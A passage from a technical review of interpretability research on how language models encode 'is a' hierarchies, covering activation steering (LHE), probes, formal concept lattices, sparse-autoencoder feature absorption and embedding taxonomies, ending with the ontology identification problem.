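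If "eagle" and the bird vector move to (3, 1), the step from animal to bird becomes (1, 1), which isn't orthogonal to the animal vector, (2, 0). Adding the animal vector then raises "eagle" by 6 and "dog" by only 4, so any push towards animals also favours birds. Park and colleagues proved in general that if every class has a vector that meets their requirements, the step from a class to any of its subclasses is orthogonal to the vector for the class. The bird vector then consists of the animal vector plus a separate part for what distinguishes birds from other animals.

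### Classes from WordNet

To test this, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of "is a" relations. They took 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small open model. They estimated a vector for each class from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale from 0 (not a member) to 1 (full member), the held-out nouns averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out nouns also averaged about 0. The difference between a child class's vector and its parent's was nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector, as predicted. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

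They also calculated the effect of adding the step from plant to animal to the text's vector. On average, the log odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of mammal words over reptile words changed by only 0.06 on average, but individual pairs varied with a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to triple the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile. All these changes depend only on the output vectors and are the same for any text, so they show how the model arranges its vocabulary but not how it reasons about animals.

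### Do nonsense classes pass too?

Which vectors count as orthogonal depends on the coordinates. Park and colleagues first rescaled the output vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the original output vector for token y, E[γ] is the average of these vectors over all tokens, and Cov(γ) is the matrix of covariances between their coordinates. Whitening changes the angles between vectors, but the model's probabilities stay the same if the text vectors are transformed to match.

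*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes almost everything orthogonal. It applies the same analysis to joy and sadness, to categories of random objects, and to a model's random output vectors before training. In each case the plots look much like those for animals.

A made-up hierarchy shows how this can happen. Whitening can put the vectors for six words in six dimensions at right angles to one another. Suppose the first three words are called "bleggs" and the first of these is also called a "lant". With the lengths that Park and colleagues use, the blegg vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The difference between them is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so these meaningless classes pass the test. Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so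 its vectors can't all be orthogonal, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly so.

Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness did not use an estimate of the joy vector. With that estimate, the cosine between the sadness vector and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68. A cosine of 0 means orthogonal, and 1 means the same direction. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the team added several. They found that even shuffled vectors passed the test as long as every word used to estimate a child class also helped to estimate its parent. They then drew a separate 70% sample for each class, so that some of the words for "bird" were missing from the sample for "animal". The real vectors stayed close to orthogonal, while the shuffled ones had a cosine of about −0.2.

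The stricter test answers the objection but also narrows the finding. Orthogonality holds in this test because an animal vector estimated from some animals also fits birds that were not used to estimate it, so the orthogonality adds little to the results on held-out words. The similarity between the vectors for related classes, such as mammals and birds, is better evidence of a hierarchy. After shuffling, the vectors for sibling classes were almost orthogonal to one another.

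The analysis covers only single tokens at the last layer. It has no vector for Babe Ruth, whose name takes several tokens, and can't show what happens in the layers where the model computes its answer.

### From Tokyo to Japan

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* removes both restrictions with a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE). To continue the prompt "Tokyo is part of", a model has to get from its activations for Tokyo to activations for Japan. LHE approximates that computation as follows:

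1. Record the activations at the last token of the child's name in an earlier layer (s), and those for the parent's name in a later layer, averaged over its tokens (o). For Llama 3.1 8B, these were layers 12 and 21.
2. Measure how a slight change to each number in s changes each number in o. Averaging over eight training examples gives a matrix W and an offset b, and with them a linear map from child to parent: R(s) = Ws + b.
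3. Invert the map, keeping only the strongest patterns in W. The result, W†, turns a parent's activations back into the kind of child activations that lead to it.
4. For each parent c, apply the inverse to all N examples with that parent, average the results, and scale the average to length 1:

ṽ_c = (1/N) × Σ W†(oₙ − b)

v_c = ṽ_c ÷ ‖ṽ_c‖

This gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the space of child activations. To read off a child's parent, the researchers choose the direction that has the largest dot product with the child's activations. To steer the model from one parent to another, they change the activations h at the last token of the child's name in every layer:

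h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

The number β sets the strength of the push. Steering succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

The study used four open models and five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. It fitted a separate map for each domain and level of the hierarchy, and tested the maps on branches that had played no part in fitting them. For locations, the maps came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the tests from Asia and Africa. On Llama 3.1 8B, LHE did better than two simpler methods:

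| Method | Correct parent read off | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| LHE | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine, a standard linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average of the activations of each parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |

LHE might have been detecting only that "Japan" is a more general term than "Tokyo", not that it is Tokyo's parent. To test this, the researchers shuffled the parents within each level of the hierarchy. Accuracy, which had ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 across the four models, fell below 0.02, so LHE was matching particular children with their own parents. Steering also depended on the direction of the push. On Llama 3.1 8B, pushes of the same size in random directions succeeded in only 0.14% of cases.

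The steering score of 0.56 overstates the control, because the new parent only has to beat the old one. In a related test that ranked all the possible answers, the intended parent came first in 31.1% of cases, up from 1.0% without steering. Pushes from one parent to another also caused errors when the researchers applied them to children of a third parent, where 21% of previously correct answers became wrong.

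The push also worked far more often in early layers, succeeding in 40% of cases when restricted to layers 1 to 10 but in only 4% when restricted to layers 12 to 21. By layer 12, the model may already have passed the information from the child's name to later positions in the text.

### Readable but hard to steer

The weak steering in Qwen3 14B varied by domain, as a comparison with Llama 3.1 8B on examples shared by all four models shows:

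| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: read | Llama 3.1 8B: steered | Qwen3 14B: read | Qwen3 14B: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Qwen must have used some information about class membership despite its low steering scores, because the study kept only relations that the model could answer correctly. Either LHE found directions that correlate with the class but aren't the main ones the model uses, or the push was the wrong way to change them.

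LHE can also make the opposite mistake and miss information the model has. In Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but placed them among the fish instead of the mammals. The model could answer these questions correctly, so the error probably comes from the method. An auditor who had only the activations might have concluded that Llama classifies dolphins as fish.

The directions that steer a model also depend on the subject. A single map for all domains and levels identified 66% of parent concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, but its steering score was only 0.36. A map fitted to one domain could often identify parents in another, but steering became much worse and almost never worked in some combinations. These models therefore don't seem to have one linear "subclass of" relation that applies to everything. However, concepts were arranged similarly within each domain, so the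 models may organise people and places in much the same way in different parts of the space.

Training a model to follow instructions also weakened steering. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-trained versions were 0.07 to 0.10 worse on steering, but only 0.04 to 0.05 worse on reading.

### If Tokyo were in France

In a hierarchy, changing an item's parent can also change its higher ancestors. Moving Tokyo to France would also put it in Western Europe and Europe, while moving it to China would keep it in Eastern Asia and Asia. The study tested whether models' answers follow this pattern by changing only the direct parent and then asking about each ancestor separately. Unlike fact editing, this leaves the weights unchanged.

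In one successful case, the researchers pushed the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. Llama 3.1 8B then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia, although nobody had changed those relations directly. Over all locations where every ancestor should change, the results were as follows:

| Method | Country changed | Region changed | Continent changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHE | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
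| Support vector machine | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Average of children | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When the old and new countries shared a region and a continent, the model kept the right ancestors in 85% of cases after an LHE push. That figure is hard to interpret alone because a push that does nothing also preserves the ancestors, which is probably why the simple average scored 87%. LHE's overall results are more impressive, since it preserved the ancestors almost as often as the other methods and changed them far more often when they should change.

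The continent changed about twice as often as the country, which is odd if the model infers the continent from the country. In at least a third of cases, the model must have moved Tokyo to Europe without moving it to France. A simpler explanation is that the direction for France already contains a component for Europe, much as Park and colleagues' bird vector contains the animal vector. Pushing the model towards France would then also push it towards Europe, without the model inferring one from the other. The researchers say that their results don't establish a step-by-step chain through the ancestors. One way to test for such a chain would be to remove the European component from the push and see whether the continent still changes when the country does.

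### What word statistics can explain

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the geometry of output vectors without assuming that a model needs it for anything. Their starting point is that words closer together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text more often. They measure this with a score for each pair of words:

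M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) ÷ ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are their overall frequencies. The score is 0 if two words appear together only as often as chance predicts. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy. For a small tree of organisms, Nava and Wyart used the curve

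f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

Suppose organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. A bird is two steps from a fish, through "animal", and four steps from a flower, through "organism". The curve then gives these similarities for the four lowest classes:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
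| tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, in effect builds its vectors from the eigenvectors of such a table. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers that keeps its shape when the table multiplies it and changes only in size. The factor by which it grows is its eigenvalue. For the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), the flower row gives 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014, or about 2.11, and the other rows give the same number with the matching sign. The table has four such patterns:

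| Pattern (flower, tree, bird, fish) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.16 | nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2.11 | plants from animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1.80 | flowers from trees |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1.80 | birds from fish |

Word2vec keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. With only two dimensions, it would separate plants from animals but give birds and fish the same vector. More dimensions add the finer splits. Nava and Wyart proved that the leading splits go from coarse to fine in balanced binary trees of any depth, as long as similarity is positive and decreases with distance. Their trees also include intermediate classes, such as plant and animal, which the four-leaf example leaves out.

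Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each top-level word. For each tree, they compared the main patterns in the real word vectors with those the theory predicts. The match was far closer than it was after shuffling the words, both in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. Vectors built from the theoretical curve alone also reproduced the near-orthogonality that Park and colleagues had found. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model, but that it does not exist because it is useful.

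### Is the structure less real if it comes from statistics?

A statistical origin doesn't make the hierarchy less real, because a language model trained on text can learn a taxonomy only from patterns in that text. We also can't tell from a structure's origin how the model uses it. Even if co-occurrence explained every direction that LHE found, pushing activations along those directions would still change the model's answers.

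Word2vec can't answer questions, yet its vectors show the same splits from coarse to fine as Gemma's. The structure is therefore less specific to language models, and finding it in Gemma is weak evidence that Gemma has any special mechanism for handling classes. Park and colleagues' requirements may describe the geometry well without explaining it.

Nava and Wyart's theory applies directly to word2vec, and they tested it on Gemma's output vectors but not on its intermediate layers. They excluded ambiguous words, so the theory doesn't cover how a model uses context to tell one sense from another. Distance in a tree is also the same in both directions, so distance alone can't establish that birds are a kind of animal rather than the reverse.

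Words that often co-occur with words from a different taxonomic group would help separate the two accounts. For example, "dolphin" probably appears in text with "shark" more often than with "bat", although dolphins and bats are both mammals. If the vector for "dolphin" lies among those for fish, co-occurrence explains its position better than taxonomy does, but if it lies among those for mammals, the model has probably learned something that average distances between words don't capture. Neither study reports such a test, and averages over hundreds of classes could hide the answer.

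### Probes that learn words instead of relations

Probes can make a model's grasp of "is a" relations look much better than it is. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues. That study trained a probe on the activations of BERT, an early language model, to tell whether one word named a class that included another. The probe was over 90% accurate when the more specific word had appeared in its training data, but below 60%, close to guessing, when both words were new. It had apparently learned about particular words rather than the relation.

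Cao and colleagues designed a much stricter test. They took nouns in ordinary sentences and trained a probe to classify pairs by six relations, including "is a kind of", "is a part of" and "means the same as", or as unrelated. The probe scores each relation r with its own matrix:

score = e_w × W_r × e_v

Here e_w and e_v are the activations for the two words. No word appeared in both training and test data, even in another form such as the plural. The researchers excluded word pairs drawn from the same sentence and trained only on direct relations, such as robin to bird and bird to animal. They also subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, which could learn only how common each relation was.

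Under these conditions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.25 above the random probe for recognising a word's class, and 0.22 for the reverse relation. A simple word-vector method scored 0.12 and 0.13. When the probe had to classify a pair correctly in both orders, Llama's score for class membership dropped to 0.18. Its score for indirect relations, such as robin to animal, averaged 0.15. The score stayed above 0.10 for relations of up to six steps, but at nine steps the probe did worse than the random one.

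These scores are far below the 0.75 that LHE achieved on the same model, but the tasks were very different. LHE used intermediate layers, a separate map for each domain and level, and prompts that asked for the parent. Cao and colleagues used the last layer and one probe for all nouns, in sentences unrelated to classification. The model may represent a robin as a bird when a prompt requires it, but not every time the word appears. The low scores are also consistent with the need for a separate map in each domain, because a single matrix for "is a kind of" would have to work for robins, hammers and emotions.

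### A human grouping that did not appear

Recent work on moral concepts shows that a model can encode the concepts in a human classification without encoding the classification itself. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, sorts six kinds of moral concern into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold communities together. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of the six on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe learned from 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones matched for length and topic.

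Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, though on very small test sets. The six directions were also partly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes for non-moral properties such as tense and sentiment. But the theory's two groups did not appear in any layer. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

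The absence of the two groups is limited evidence. Six concepts can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten probability of occurring by chance. The meaning of the shared component is also uncertain, because moral sentences are often emotional and the experiment did not test whether the probes all respond to emotion.

Reblitz-Richardson also showed how easily an experiment can create such a component. When six non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences for contrast, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice that of the moral probes, because all six directions partly measured the difference from those sentences. Anyone who compares probe directions to find out how concepts relate needs to check for this effect.

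### Starting from human hierarchies

All these studies begin with classes that people defined, so they have the same availability bias as tests with fixed questions. A probe for "mammal" may work well even if the model's most important division of animals is between pets, livestock and wild animals. The data are also simpler than real categories. LHE used only hierarchies in which each item has one parent, but a dolphin is both a mammal and a marine animal.

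Removing the questions that a model gets wrong narrows the evidence further. For Llama 3.1 8B, LHE kept about 90% of the items at the lowest level of the location hierarchy but only 44% of the most specific research topics. This filtering makes sense for studying how a model represents what it knows, but it removes the cases that matter most for an audit, where the model's classification is wrong.

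Researchers could instead keep the wrong answers and check whether the activations match the model's answer or the correct one. If they matched the wrong answer, the method would be reading the model's own classification. If they matched the correct one, the model might encode a fact that it fails to use, or the probe might have supplied the human hierarchy. To find classes that nobody specified in advance, researchers need methods that start from the activations, such as formal concept lattices and sparse autoencoders.

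## Turning internal activations into an explicit graph or lattice

Researchers can compute classes and the order among them from a table of which things have which attributes, so they don't need to start with a ready-made hierarchy. The mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced this method, called formal concept analysis, in the early 1980s.

### From a table to a lattice

Here is a table of three animals and three attributes:

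| | Gives milk | Lives in the sea | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | yes | yes | no |
| Shark | no | yes | no |
| Bat | yes | no | yes |

A formal concept is a set of animals together with all the attributes they share, where no other animal in the table has all those attributes. To find one, choose some attributes, collect the animals that have all of them, and then collect everything those animals have in common. Starting from "flies" gives the bat. The bat also gives milk, so the concept consists of the bat and both attributes. There are eight ways to choose from three attributes (including choosing none), and they lead to six concepts:

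| Animals | Shared attributes | Everyday name |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin, shark, bat | none | animal |
| dolphin, bat | gives milk | mammal |
| dolphin, shark | lives in the sea | sea animal |
| dolphin | gives milk, lives in the sea | marine mammal |
| bat | gives milk, flies | flying mammal |
| none | all three | none |

One concept falls under another if every animal in the first also belongs to the second. Marine mammals fall under both mammals and sea animals, so a concept can have two parents. The order is called a lattice because any two concepts have a most specific concept above both and a most general one below both. For example, "mammal" is the most specific concept above marine and flying mammals.

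The everyday names are not part of the analysis, and the lattice is only as accurate as the table. Everything in this table that flies also gives milk, so the lattice supports the axiom "whatever flies gives milk", which adding an eagle to the table would refute. Even a table filled in at random would produce a lattice. Evidence that a language model organises concepts in this way therefore has to come from the entries in the table, not from the existence of a lattice.

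### Filling in the table from BERT

Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, took the entries from BERT, a masked language model, which means that it learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. They hid part of a sentence such as "The dolphin is an animal that can swim" and recorded the probability that BERT gave to the missing word. They did this with three wordings for each pair and kept either the average or the highest probability, p. They then turned the probabilities into yes or no:

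entry = yes if (log p − lowest log p) ÷ (highest log p − lowest log p) > α

The lowest and highest values come from the whole table, and the threshold α worked best at about 0.6. The same threshold applies to every entry, so a rare word may get "no" everywhere just because BERT seldom predicts it.

Xiong and Staab compared the results with reference tables of the official languages of regions, the behaviours of animals, and the symptoms of diseases. The correct match ranked first 75% of the time for languages but only about 8% of the time for animals, perhaps partly because an animal has many correct behaviours and only one can rank first. They also tested whether the probabilities could identify which concepts each object belonged to. The F1 scores were about 0.70 for languages and 0.65 for animals, compared with at most 0.23 and 0.40 when they measured distances between BERT's vectors.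 BERT failed almost completely on diseases, but BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical text, scored 0.61.

Some of the resulting concepts have no common name. One consists of the regions where both German and French are official languages, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. The researchers listed the regions and languages and wrote the sentences, but they did not list this class in advance. The entries come from BERT's output probabilities, and the order is derived mathematically from those entries. The method is therefore a form of systematic questioning and does not show how BERT's activations represent the classes.

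### Attributes that cut the activation space in half

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, moves the table inside the model. The paper combines formal concept analysis with the linear representation hypothesis, so each attribute m has a direction d in the space of activations and a threshold τ. An object with activations v has the attribute if

v · d ≥ τ

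The attribute "can fly" cuts the space in two, with animals that fly on one side and all others on the other. A concept with several attributes is the region where the sides that have those attributes overlap. Adding an attribute never enlarges the region, so narrower concepts lie inside broader ones.

Xiong proves that any such set of directions and thresholds gives a lattice. The thresholds produce a table, and every table has a lattice, as in the coin-toss case. The experiments therefore have to show that the directions give the correct entries in that table.

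For five parts of WordNet (animals, plants, food, events and cognition), GPT-4o generated a list of attributes and labeled which concepts had them. Xiong fitted a direction for each attribute to these labels in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On average, Llama's directions recovered GPT-4o's labels with an F1 score of 0.83 for animals and 0.72 for events, while random directions scored 0.45 and 0.49.

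To predict whether A is a kind of B, Xiong checks whether A has the attributes that stand out in B:

inclusion(A, B) = Σ w_B(m) × s_A(m) ÷ Σ w_B(m)

Here s_A(m) measures from 0 to 1 how clearly A has attribute m, and the weight w_B(m) increases with how strongly B shows it. Suppose "bird" has a weight of 2 for feathers and 1 for flying. A sparrow with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.87, while a bat with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.37. With this measure, Llama's activations matched WordNet's "is a" relations with an F1 score of 0.77 for animals and 0.70 for cognition. A simpler method based on averages scored 0.67 and 0.57.

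The results for combining concepts are less convincing. The concept below both "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both, but the top answers were horse, pony, stallion, mare and foal, which look like neighbours of the word "horse". The formula also gives the combined concept the lower of the two scores for each attribute. It should use the higher, because something that is both a horse and a zebra would have every attribute of each.

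GPT-4o thus supplied both the attributes and the answers, and the directions came from fitting. The experiments showed that the other models' activations contain enough information to reproduce most of GPT-4o's table using linear boundaries. Xiong did not intervene to test whether the models use those boundaries.

### Sparse autoencoders, splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders need no list of attributes. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and a decoder uses z to reconstruct x:

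z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_e and W_d are matrices, and b_e and b_d are offsets. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active, either by penalising activity or by keeping only the largest values, for example the top 64. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. People or another language model have to name the features, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

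Feature splitting makes it hard to read a taxonomy off these features, because it spreads one broad concept over several narrower features. A small dictionary might have one feature for mammals, while a larger one has separate features for dolphins, bats and dogs. The taxonomy's level of detail therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, does more damage. Suppose the activations for a text about dolphins are (1, 1), where the first number stands for "mammal" and the second for whatever is special about dolphins. An autoencoder can reconstruct them in two ways:

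- with a "mammal" feature that adds (1, 0) and a "dolphin" feature that adds (0, 1)
- with only a "dolphin" feature that adds (1, 1).

Both are exact, but using the single feature is sparser, so training favours it. The "dolphin" feature now fires without the "mammal" feature, which still fires for mammals that have no feature of their own.

If the "dolphin" feature is active and the "mammal" feature is not, reading active features as statements implies that the text is about a dolphin but not a mammal, which contradicts the axiom that every dolphin is a mammal. The error comes from this reading, because the model's activations still contain the information about mammals, as does the direction of the "dolphin" feature. A program that links features that are active together would also miss the link from dolphin to mammal. Switching off the "mammal" feature to test whether the model still outputs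 that dolphins produce milk would change nothing, because the feature was already inactive.

### What a hierarchy of features should satisfy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of features:

| Requirement | Example with "mammal" as parent and "dolphin" as child |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can recognise what each feature responds to. |
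| Abstractness | "Mammal" responds to more varied inputs than "dolphin". |
| Sibling similarity | "Dolphin", "bat" and the other children resemble one another. |
| Activation implication | When "dolphin" is active, "mammal" is active too. |
| Activation dominance | "Mammal" is usually at least as active as "dolphin". |
| Frequent refinement | When "mammal" is active, at least one child usually is too. |
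| Conditional correlation | The more active the children are, the more active "mammal" is. |

Two of their metrics measure how well a parent p keeps up with its child c, where a_p and a_c are the strengths of the two features:

implication(p, c) = Pr(p is active | c is active)

dominance(p, c) = Pr(a_p ≥ a_c | both are active)

If the "dolphin" feature is active for 100 inputs and the "mammal" feature is also active for 40 of these, the implication score is 0.4. If "mammal" is at least as strongly active as "dolphin" for 10 of those 40, the dominance score is 0.25. Low implication indicates ordinary absorption. Low dominance can indicate what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which a strong child feature weakens its parent's activation without reducing it to zero.

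The six types of autoencoder tested were all trained on visual data. The activations came from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and from the language model Gemma 4 as it processed images without text, so the scores may not hold for the features a language model uses to process text.

Five of the six types don't produce a hierarchy, so Grandien and colleagues made one by linking two features if the parent was active in about 90% of the cases where the child was. This rule guarantees high implication scores and keeps the worst cases of absorption out of the graph. Even so, the graph for a standard autoencoder on CLIP included about a third of its 6,144 features, and parents were mostly more general than their children. However, nearly all of the graph had only two levels, and parents were often weaker than their children.

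The best results came from a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the activations at several levels of sparsity at once. Its graph had 3,341 features, of which 1,147 were on the third level or below. But soft absorption remained in every type of autoencoder that produced a graph, with many families of features in which the parent became weaker as its children became stronger.

Imposing a hierarchy on the features did not make them a taxonomy. In one design, each of 361 parent features has 16 children, which can be active only when their parent is. Most of the children did not correspond to any recognisable concept, and the parents were almost always more specific than their children.

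The Matryoshka graph also contains links that an ontology engineer would reject. It places chickens under "birds" and divides them into roosters, hens and eggs, but an egg is not a kind of chicken. The study allows such links because it counts any more specific aspect of a concept as a child, such as a tennis racket under tennis. Another parent, "pool", covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from captioned images and the captions use the same word for all three. This grouping is useful for understanding how CLIP groups images, but it would be an error in a true taxonomy.

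### A graph of biology from a language model's features

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built graphs from the text features of Gemma 2. They ran a biology textbook through the model and shortlisted 30,000 features that were more typical of this book than of textbooks on history and geology, or were concentrated in particular chapters. An automated reviewer then checked whether each feature's description fitted the sentences that activated the feature, belonged to biology and was distinctive.

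One graph links features that appear in the same sentences, with a weight for each pair:

J(a, b) = C(a, b) ÷ (C(a) + C(b) − C(a, b))

C(a) is the number of sentences in which feature a is active, and C(a, b) is the number in which both a and b are active. If "dolphin" is active in 20 sentences, "mammal" in 50, and both in 15, the weight is 15 ÷ 55, or 0.27. The weight is the same in both directions, so it can't show which class is broader.

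In the sentence-level graph, links between features from the same chapter carried 87% of the total weight. Winnicki and colleagues see this as evidence that the graph recovers the subject's organisation, since they did not arrange it by chapter. However, they used the chapters to select features, and a graph of the textbook's words would probably also connect "lung" with "trachea". Without a comparison between the two graphs, it is hard to say how much of the structure comes from the model and how much from the book.

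Their other graph has arrows from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. It uses a transcoder, a sparse network that approximates the model's computation from one layer to the next. An arrow is strong when the earlier feature, a matching unit of the transcoder and the later feature are all active in the same place. This graph comes closer to showing what the model does with a concept, but the researchers did not test the arrows by changing features, and they say the arrows are not a literal account of causes in the model.

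The links come from activations measured on a chosen book, but the words on both graphs, including the relations that make the links readable as triples, are another system's automatic interpretation. These labels can easily be wrong. One feature was described as "yellow", but its link to "national park" came mostly from sentences about Yellowstone. To catch such cases, the labelling program looks at sentences where only one of the two features is active.

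### Building a known taxonomy into the features

In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) specify the taxonomy in advance instead of discovering it. They trained GPT-2 small on facts about 18 animals and their classes. They then stacked three autoencoders on its activations, reserving one feature for each animal, one for each of six classes such as mammal and fish, and one each for vertebrates and invertebrates.

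Training uses only questions about particular animals. If the lowest autoencoder gives high probabilities to cow, antelope or bat, the program adds up the probabilities within each category, finds that "mammal" has the largest total, and trains the next autoencoder to activate "mammal". This directly counteracts absorption, because the parent must fire whenever one of its children does.

For questions about the 18 animals, the right class was the most active 87% of the time. Guo and colleagues also tried 24 animals that had no feature of their own:

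| Method | Correct class | Vertebrate or invertebrate |
|---|---|---|
| TaxoSAE | 63.9% | 76.1% |
| Best-matching features from ordinary autoencoders | 26.0% | 56.8% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 50.0% |

The supplied taxonomy did not contain these animals, so it can't explain this result by itself. The activations must have contained something that placed them. It may have been similarity, because the lowest autoencoder tended to mistake a pig for a cow and a tuna for a salmon. The new mammals were the pig, dog, horse and lion, which all look like typical mammals, so a dolphin would have been a better test. The features also did badly when a question was about a class itself. For questions about vertebrates or invertebrates in general, the right feature won 50.6% of the time, about the same as always choosing one feature.

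Interventions had mixed success. Switching off an animal or a class removed the answers about it and left at least 91% of the other answers correct. Replacing one animal with another, such as a cow with an eagle, made the model give the new animal's answer in 43.6% of cases. In a second taxonomy, about relations such as birthplace and employer, replacement worked in 84.7% of cases. When Guo and colleagues removed the part of the training that enforces this second taxonomy, both readout and replacement fell to roughly the level of random features. The training had therefore imposed almost all of the hierarchy in the features. TaxoSAE could be useful for steering a model with a taxonomy that someone already trusts, but it is poor evidence of how GPT-2 would have classified animals by itself.

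### Taxonomies from search vectors

In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) looked for hierarchy in embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that search engines can find related texts. They chose models trained so that the first 64 or 128 numbers of a vector work as a rougher version of the whole vector.

The raw vectors already contained some of the hierarchy before the researchers trained anything. A measure computed from these vectors correctly identified the more general of two linked concepts in 69% of parent–child pairs, and in 91% of pairs at least two levels apart. For siblings, where neither concept is more general, the measure gave 50%, the result expected by chance.

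To get an actual tree, they trained a small probe called PEEL on 80% of the links in a taxonomy of 8,033 Wikipedia categories. The probe gives each concept 128 numbers, and every number of a parent should be no larger than the matching number of its child. The penalty for making i the parent of j adds up the violations:

v(i, j) = Σ max(0, f_k(i) − f_k(j))²

Here f_k(i) is the k-th number of concept i. Suppose each concept has only two numbers, (1, 0) for "animal" and (2, 1) for "dolphin". Making "animal" the parent of "dolphin" gives a penalty of 0, while the reverse gives 1 + 1 = 2. An algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total penalty, and for Wikipedia the program adds further low-penalty links.

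Kim and Joe report scores of 0.885 for Wikipedia and 0.931 for a small taxonomy of research fields that the probe had not seen. These scores compare the neighbourhoods of concepts and give credit for similar names, and PEEL started with the correct names. When only exact links count, PEEL recovered 18 of the 60 links between research fields and only 11% of the links in the Wikipedia taxonomy, even though it had trained on most of the Wikipedia links. A tree can therefore have a plausible overall shape even when most of its concepts have the wrong parent.

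The tree also depends on how much of the vector one uses. Across five lengths, 99% of the concepts changed parents. "Mathematics" had one child with 64 numbers, 19 with 256 and 68 with 768. Kim and Joe describe these trees as complementary hierarchies at different resolutions. But few of the broad links survived, and most should have if a longer vector only added detail. The vectors do seem to contain information about which concepts are general, but the particular parents depend much more on the probe, the tree algorithm and the chosen length.

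### Concepts without a human word

People can easily understand the concept "regions where German and French are official languages", even though no single word names it. A model might also have concepts that nobody understands. Automatic naming can hide these, because a naming program always returns some words. In the study by Grandien and colleagues, one feature responded mainly to birds in flight against an open sky, but the naming program labeled it "asheville", the name of a city in North Carolina.

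AI alignment researchers use the term "ontology identification problem" for the difficulty of finding what corresponds to a human concept in a system that may divide up the world differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is a machine built to make diamonds, which its designers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine later models the world as protons, neutrons and electrons, it may have no variable for a carbon atom, and someone must work out which arrangements of particles count as one. The same problem affects attempts to elicit latent knowledge, because even an honest report of what a model knows has to be translated into human concepts.

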